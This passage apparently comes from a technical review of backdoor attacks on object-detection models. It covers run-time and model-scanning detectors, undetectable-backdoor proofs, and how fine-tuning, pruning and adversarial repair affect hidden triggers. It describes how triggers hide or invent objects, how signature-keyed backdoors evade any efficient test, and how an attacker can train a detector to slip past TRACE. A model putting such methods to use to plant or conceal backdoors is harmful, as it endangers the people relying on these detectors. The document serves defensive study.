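| Every object vanishes | 70 of 72 | 24 of 36 | 0 of 72 |
| Every object changes class | 66 of 72 | 31 of 36 | 0 of 72 |

DistScan wrongly flagged one of the 72 clean detectors in the test with vanishing objects and none in the other two tests. MIA wrongly flagged 15 of 36 clean detectors in the test with changed classes.

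MIA measures how strongly the stage that proposes regions disagrees with the stage that classifies them. With a disappearance backdoor, the proposal stage may report an object in a region that the classifier labels as background. Across four two-stage designs in Zhang's own experiments, the average disagreement was 0.46 to 0.55 for clean models and 0.61 to 0.72 for backdoored ones. But the algorithm takes in images that already carry the trigger, so those experiments do not show that MIA works when the trigger is unknown.

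DistScan's rates are probably too optimistic for a buyer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise accuracy on the same models they used for scoring. Each setting also had only 18 clean detectors, and zero false alarms among 18 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 15 per cent. DistScan's AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was still between 0.91 and 1.00. On another 360 models, which added YOLOv8, DETR and *BadDet*'s three other attacks, its average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN.

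The results also depend on details that a buyer would have to get right. For Faster R-CNN, DistScan uses crops that each show one object, because the second stage learns from such regions. When it used randomly chosen full images instead, its accuracy on COCO fell from 95 to 69 per cent (guessing would give 50). Raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 had almost the same effect.

DistScan needs the detector's raw predictions and the class counts of its training data, but not the weights. A company that offers its detector only through an online service may provide neither the predictions nor the counts. The counts normally come from whoever trained the detector, and a dishonest supplier could adjust them to match the backdoored model's predictions. Counts from a known public dataset would be safer.

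### Checking images as they arrive

A run-time check examines each image while the detector is in use. It doesn't have to guess the trigger, because an attacker who wants to use the backdoor has to show the trigger to the camera. A clean test set doesn't contain the trigger. But a run-time check can warn the owner only once an attack has begun.

Chan and colleagues proposed an early version, Detector Cleanse, alongside their attacks in *BadDet*. It blends each predicted box with pieces of 100 clean objects and runs the detector again each time. Blending makes an ordinary car look less like a car, so the predicted class becomes uncertain, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same prediction. The method measures this uncertainty as entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability goes to one class, and flags the image if the average entropy is unusually low or high.

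The idea came from a method for classifiers, which give one answer per image. Detectors give many, so testing each box separately produces more false alarms per image. If 5 per cent of ordinary boxes look suspicious by chance, an image with seven independent boxes has about a 30 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of containing at least one. The test also misses a backdoor that makes a pedestrian vanish, because there is no box to blend.

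*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a method intended to handle vanished objects. It needs only the detector's final output and some public photographs, and combines two tests.

TRACE first blends 30 different background pictures faintly into the image and records how much the confidence of each detected object varies. Detectors partly rely on context, so their confidence in a real person or surfboard changes with the background. Confidence in a phantom "person" produced by a trigger stays almost constant because the detector has learned to link the trigger directly to the class, so very low variance is suspicious.

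Some real objects are just as stable. A stop sign always has the same shape and colour, so a detector recognises it against nearly any background. TRACE compares each stable object with a reference picture of its class and ignores it if the two look alike.

The second test uses this stability to search for vanished objects. TRACE pastes a small picture of a stop sign at many positions in the image. In a clean image, the detector finds the sign almost everywhere. Near a trigger that hides objects, the detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply. When the sign completely covers the trigger, detection returns to normal, and hidden objects may reappear. Large changes in confidence between positions therefore suggest a trigger, even though the original output contained nothing to inspect.

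TRACE scores an image by adding the evidence from both tests:

score = σ(variance across stop-sign positions) − σ(lowest variance across backgrounds)

The function σ maps each variance to a number between 0 and 1, and a high score marks the image as suspicious.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and DETR, using three datasets. The table gives the AUROC for separating triggered images from clean ones, for YOLOv5 on COCO.

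| Attack | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| False object at the trigger | 0.913 | 0.650 |
| Object of one class vanishes | 0.880 | 0.692 |
| Triggered object changes class | 0.932 | 0.590 |
| Every object changes class | 0.924 | 0.608 |
| Triggered object of any class vanishes | 0.868 | 0.669 |
| Two natural objects together as the trigger | 0.817 | 0.662 |
| Every object vanishes | 0.968 | 0.730 |

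On COCO, TRACE averages 0.82 for DETR and 0.85 for Faster R-CNN. The Detector Cleanse figures come from a re-implementation, because the original code was not public. In *Supplementary Material for “Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models”*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues add that Detector Cleanse uses different criteria for different attacks, so a defender would have to know the attack in advance. They say TRACE does worse on pairs of natural objects because the same features are harmless in one image and a trigger in another.

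The paper gives no false-alarm rates, which matter more for a camera than for a one-off scan. If the scores of clean and triggered images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.9 means that a threshold with 1 per cent false alarms catches about 30 per cent of triggered images. At 30 frames per second, that threshold would produce 18 false alarms a minute. Combining scores from several frames could help, but neighbouring frames are so similar that many errors would repeat. The recommended settings also require about 80 extra runs of the detector per image, which is too slow for most vehicles.

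An attacker who knows about TRACE and controls the training can also weaken it. In one such test, the AUROC for detecting a disappearance attack fell to 0.58, little better than guessing, while the attack still succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues emphasise that evading TRACE makes the attack less effective, but a backdoor that escapes the check and works that often is still a concern for a car's owner.

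### Inspecting the training set

An owner who has the training data can search it for poisoned images, although clean mAP does not show which images to examine. TrojAI excluded this approach because many organisations receive a finished model without its training data.

A practical first step is to run a trusted detector, trained on other data, over the training images and list where its output differs from the annotations. The newly trained detector is unsuitable because it may have learned to reproduce the false labels. The list will include unmarked objects, boxes without an object and objects with the wrong class. Most will be honest mistakes, so the owner then has to crop the disputed regions and look for a recurring pattern. If one turns up, the owner can paste it onto clean test images and measure its effect as a known trigger, which is easier than searching for an unknown one.

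Spectral methods search for such a pattern in the network's internal features rather than in the pixels. Suppose a share ρ of the examples contains a trigger that moves their features by a distance s in one direction, and that clean examples have variance v in that direction. The total variance becomes

v + ρ(1 − ρ)s²

The method finds the direction with the largest variance and inspects the examples that lie farthest along it. With v = 1 and s = 6, poisoning raises the variance from 1 to 2.71 when ρ = 5 per cent, but only to 1.06 when ρ = 0.16 per cent. Ordinary differences between images could easily hide the smaller increase.

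With a detector, the owner also has to decide what counts as an example. The features of a whole street scene mix one triggered pedestrian with cars, trees and road, which weakens the signal. Separate features for each annotated object give a clearer signal but leave out a pedestrian whose box the attacker deleted. Candidate regions from a trusted detector would include that pedestrian, but they could still miss the clean-label attack that scatters patches over empty background, where neither the annotations nor the trusted detector marks an object.

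Manoj and Blum found that filtering out poisoned data is nearly equivalent to training a model that resists backdoors. This suggests that no simple filter will work for all triggers, because such a filter would also solve much of the robust training problem.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A search can fail because the method is poor or because no practical method exists. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no practical method exists for some backdoors. Their attacker delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the attacker change any input very slightly so that the classifier gives a chosen answer. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient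 if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Their first construction works with any classifier. It resembles the program that checks each image for a yellow square, but checks instead for a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can verify. The attacker hides the signature in tiny changes to the input. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the original one. A tester might eventually try a yellow square, but would have to break the signature scheme to find a valid signature. Even someone who can query both the original and the altered classifier cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ, so tests on clean data give both the same score.

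Someone who reads the program could notice the signature check, but the second construction stays hidden even from an inspector who has the complete weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that computes randomly chosen features of the input and then trains a simple classifier on them. The attacker follows the training procedure on the given data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling these numbers from untampered ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer.

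These theorems matter to someone who downloads trained weights, because they show that no scanner can rule out a backdoor in every model. They do not show that the backdoors tested in this field are undetectable. The proofs concern classifiers and assume that the attacker builds the model or controls its random numbers. An attacker who only publishes a dataset can do neither, since the user's software draws the random numbers and trains the model.

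Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably fail their stricter standard, because spectral methods can find its traces. They do not prove this, which leaves open whether every backdoor from poisoned data leaves a trace that an efficient test could find.

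## What later fine-tuning on clean data does to a backdoor

Many users download a detector and fine-tune it on their own images. A backdoor can survive this even if every image is clean and correctly annotated, because fine-tuning corrects only the mistakes the detector makes on those images.

### Why clean images may not reach the backdoor

A feature that responds only to the trigger is zero in every clean image, so clean images give no gradient for its weight (v in the two-feature model). *Fine-Pruning* (2018), by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, explains that fine-tuning does not change the weights of neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, because accuracy on those inputs does not depend on those weights. For the same reason, *BAN* (2024) adds noise to the neurons during fine-tuning, choosing the noise to activate the backdoor.

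Weight decay shrinks these weights, but usually slowly. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.0005, a weight of 8 is still 7.96 after 10,000 steps, and halving it would take about 1.4 million steps.

Fine-tuning on clean data can also disable a backdoor without changing the backdoor's own weights. After 1,900 steps of poisoned training without weight decay, the two-feature model had w = 4.0 and v = 5.1, so the backdoor worked. About 1,100 more steps on only clean data would leave v at 5.1 but raise w above 5.1, so the model would again classify the triggered car as a car. If v started at 8, this would take about 29,000 steps.

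Finally, fine-tuning can change features that the backdoor shares with the clean task. *Fine-Pruning* tests this on a Faster R-CNN with a backdoor that makes it misread traffic signs. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate of an ordinary backdoor only from 99.1 to 92.1 per cent. When the attacker had confined the backdoor to neurons that clean images also activate, the rate fell from 89.9 to 41.9 per cent. Two other networks did not fit this pattern, since fine-tuning removed both kinds of backdoor completely in face recognition and weakened the ordinary kind slightly more in speech recognition. Real backdoors probably rely on a mixture of dormant neurons and neurons shared with the clean task.

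Shared weights may not move far either, because a detector that already handles the fine-tuning images well produces only small gradients. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned image classifiers that had four kinds of backdoor. The clean loss fell, but three of the four backdoors still worked. When they moved the weights further along the straight line from the original network to the fine-tuned one, up to twice the distance, attack success fell sharply and the clean loss rose little. Fine-tuning had apparently moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough. Their proposed repair method pushes some of the weights as far from their starting values as the clean loss allows.

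A backdoor with distinct features can be easy to remove. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) finds that when 10 per cent of a classifier's training data is poisoned, triggered and clean images form separate clusters in the network's features, and retraining the last layer easily removes the backdoor. At 1 per cent, the clusters overlap and the backdoor survives. Two clusters can be far apart and still activate many of the same neurons, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the account in *Fine-Pruning*.

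### From poisoned COCO to clean VOC

In 2022, Chan and colleagues tested what happens when a user downloads a backdoored detector and fine-tunes it. They trained detectors on poisoned COCO images, fine-tuned them on clean VOC images, and then pasted triggers into VOC test images.

| Effect of the trigger | Faster R-CNN, before | Faster R-CNN, after | YOLOv3, before | YOLOv3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
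| A false person appears | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| A person disappears | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| The triggered object becomes "person" | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
| Every object becomes "person" | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

The rates before fine-tuning come from COCO test images and the rates after it come from VOC, so fine-tuning is not the only difference. But VOC images are not harder to attack in this way, since detectors poisoned directly on VOC reached 62 to 88 per cent in the two misclassification attacks.

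Chan and colleagues explain the pattern by what the detector must retain for each backdoor to work. To report a false person, it only needs to recognise the trigger, whatever else is in the image. To hide a person, the trigger offsets the person's features. Misclassification depends on the features of many other classes, and some of these differ between the datasets. In VOC, for example, "tv" includes computers and laptops, while COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector label only 5 per cent of "tv" objects as people, compared with 38 per cent of cars. Different class definitions cannot fully explain the drop, because a car is much the same in both datasets and 38 per cent is still below the overall rates before fine-tuning.

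The zero gradient on trigger-only weights applies equally to all four attacks, so it does not predict this pattern by itself. It explains more when combined with the effect of fine-tuning on clean features. A triggered car still looks like a car, and fine-tuning on VOC strengthens the link between those features and the label "car", whereas a false person on an empty road has no real object whose features could counteract the trigger. But VOC also contains thousands of people, so by the same reasoning the disappearance backdoor should have weakened a lot. It lost only 17 points in Faster R-CNN and 6.5 in YOLOv3.

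The trigger could also remain harmful when the attack success rate was low. In the attack on every object, a single trigger in the corner of the image lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP, measured against the true annotations, from 75.6 to 47.7. A corner patch covers few objects, so the drop probably came from part of the backdoor surviving in another form, such as making the detector miss objects.

*Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), the T-shirt study by Ma and colleagues, includes a similar test with CenterNet, in which a user retrains a backdoored VOC detector on VOC and about 6,000 COCO images so that it also recognises elephants and stop signs. The average attack success rate over 16 videos fell from 99 to 79 per cent. It stayed at 100 per cent in four videos, and the lowest rate in any video was 53 per cent. Adding classes required the user to replace the final layer's weights, so the backdoor must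 have survived in earlier layers. Clean accuracy on the original classes hardly changed.

### Fine-tuning on a few clean images

Someone who suspects a backdoor may try to remove it by fine-tuning the detector on a small set of trusted images. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored Faster R-CNN on a tenth of their clean test images, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with YOLOv5. On triggered images, mAP stayed below 15 for Faster R-CNN and below 13 for YOLOv5, so the trigger still did damage, though extra boxes could account for part of the low scores.

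*BadDet+* counts individual objects instead. It fine-tunes on 50 or 100 clean traffic-sign images, about 2 or 4 per cent of the training set, with ten random selections of each size. It compares plain fine-tuning with sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which calculates each gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher, to favour weights that tolerate small changes. Before fine-tuning, 84 to 98 per cent of triggered signs disappeared. Afterwards the rate was lower, but in most cases still above 40 per cent. Misclassification backdoors also remained a threat, except that sharpness-aware fine-tuning worked well against the original *BadDet* attack on FCOS.

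Pruning, which removes the neurons least active on clean images, has not been a reliable alternative. In *Fine-Pruning*, pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the success of the traffic-sign attack from 99.1 to 28.8 per cent. But when Luo and colleagues pruned their detector, its mAP on triggered images fell further instead of recovering. Zhang and colleagues also saw no recovery and suggest that backdoor and clean neurons overlap. If they do, dormant neurons cannot be the main reason these backdoors survive fine-tuning. Small gradients on shared weights are a more likely reason.

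### Adversarial fine-tuning

In May 2026, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, who also wrote *BadDet+*, described a repair method for detectors in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*. They train the detector on clean images together with altered copies meant to set off the backdoor. The defender does not need to know the trigger or whether it hides objects or changes their class.

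One component of the method creates substitutes for the unknown trigger. It picks an object that the detector finds correctly and adjusts the pixels inside its box, by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels, until the detector gets the object wrong. Let τ be the confidence threshold for a detection. The search combines two losses:

a = log(1 + e^(τ − highest wrong-class score))

b = log(1 + e^(highest score of any class − τ))

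Lowering *a* pushes the object towards a wrong class, and lowering *b* makes it disappear. The search weights *a* by e^(−a) / (e^(−a) + e^(−b)) and *b* by the remainder, so it favours whichever mistake is easier to cause. The preference is mild because scores lie between 0 and 1, which keeps both weights between 0.38 and 0.62 at a threshold of 0.5.

The other component is an extra training loss on the altered object:

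log(1 + e^(τ − true-class score)) + log(1 + e^(highest wrong-class score − τ))

The correction raises the true class's score above the threshold and pushes the scores of all other classes below it. Dunnett and colleagues apply it only to predictions matched to that object, so that the many background predictions do not dilute it. They leave the feature extractor unchanged, so a repaired detector may still recognise the trigger internally but no longer act on it.

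They tested the method on FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO, using about 5 per cent of the clean training data (100 traffic-sign images or 500 VOC images). The table gives medians over detectors, attacks and random selections of images. The simpler version alters randomly chosen objects to raise their ordinary class error and omits the extra loss. The true detection rate covers only the misclassification attacks.

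| Test images | Repair | Clean mAP, relative to before | Attack success after | True detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Plain fine-tuning | 105.3% | 72.2% | 35.9% |
| Traffic signs | Adversarial, full method | 90.5% | 3.7% | 86.1% |
| Traffic signs | Adversarial, simpler version | 100.9% | 8.1% | 91.7% |
| VOC | Plain fine-tuning | 98.1% | 94.5% | 9.8% |
| VOC | Pruning | 72.1% | 96.7% | 3.1% |
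| VOC | Adversarial, full method | 90.0% | 16.3% | 67.6% |
| VOC | Adversarial, simpler version | 99.4% | 38.0% | 65.3% |

For comparison, *BadDet+* reports success rates of 83 to 93 per cent for the same attacks and detector designs on traffic signs before any repair.

In the VOC test of plain fine-tuning, the clean images came from the same dataset as the poisoned ones, and the misclassification backdoors survived, with fewer than 10 per cent of triggered objects still detected under their true class. This supports Chan and colleagues' explanation that switching from COCO to VOC helped to break such backdoors in their 2022 work, although they also fine-tuned on thousands of images rather than 500.

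The overall medians overstate how well the full method works against disappearance attacks, because two of the three attacks tested change an object's class instead. With the full method, the median attack success rate on traffic signs was 1.4 per cent for misclassification but 25.1 per cent for disappearance. The disappearance rate was 13.8 per cent without the extra loss and 9.1 per cent with the simpler version, which did not reduce clean mAP. On VOC, the disappearance rate with the full method was 37.9 per cent.

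The full method still works with less data. With 1.25 per cent of the training set, or about 25 traffic-sign images, the median attack success rate was 10.8 per cent on traffic signs and 26.9 per cent on VOC. The method does not cover attacks that make false objects appear, which were the most persistent in Chan and colleagues' experiment.

### Clean mAP after a repair

An owner who judges a repair by clean mAP can easily draw the wrong conclusion. On traffic signs, plain fine-tuning raised clean mAP by 5.3 per cent, but the backdoor still worked 72 per cent of the time. The same proportional rise would lift one of the poisoned FCOS detectors in *BadDet+* from 55.9 to 58.9, just above the 58.5 of its clean counterpart, so the owner would think it had fully recovered. The full adversarial method nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered clean mAP by almost a tenth.

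A backdoor can survive a large loss of clean mAP. Pruning on VOC removed more than a quarter of clean mAP but left the attack success rate at 97 per cent. After Chan and colleagues' fine-tuning, two Faster R-CNN detectors had the same clean mAP of 75.6. In one, the trigger still produced a false person detection 94 per cent of the time, while in the other it made the detector misclassify only 14 per cent of objects as people.

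Zhang compares two ways to repair the same disappearance backdoor on COCO. The first is plain fine-tuning, and the second resets the part of the detector whose outputs are least consistent with the rest, then fine-tunes on clean images. For Faster R-CNN, mAP on clean images fell from 33.7 before repair to 28.1 with plain fine-tuning and 28.5 with the reset. On triggered images, mAP was 14.9 after plain fine-tuning and 28.5 after the reset method.

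The reset probably works less well than these figures suggest. For all four detectors tested, each detector's mAP after the reset is the same on clean and triggered images to three decimal places. The trigger was a white patch covering 1 per cent of each object, and in Luo and colleagues' tests a similar patch lowered the mAP of even clean detectors by 2 to 4 points. Still, the gap between the two repairs on triggered images is large. For the other three designs, clean mAP was 0.5 to 1.7 points higher after plain fine-tuning than after the reset, so an owner who chose by clean mAP would have kept the detector that still lost about half its mAP when the trigger appeared.
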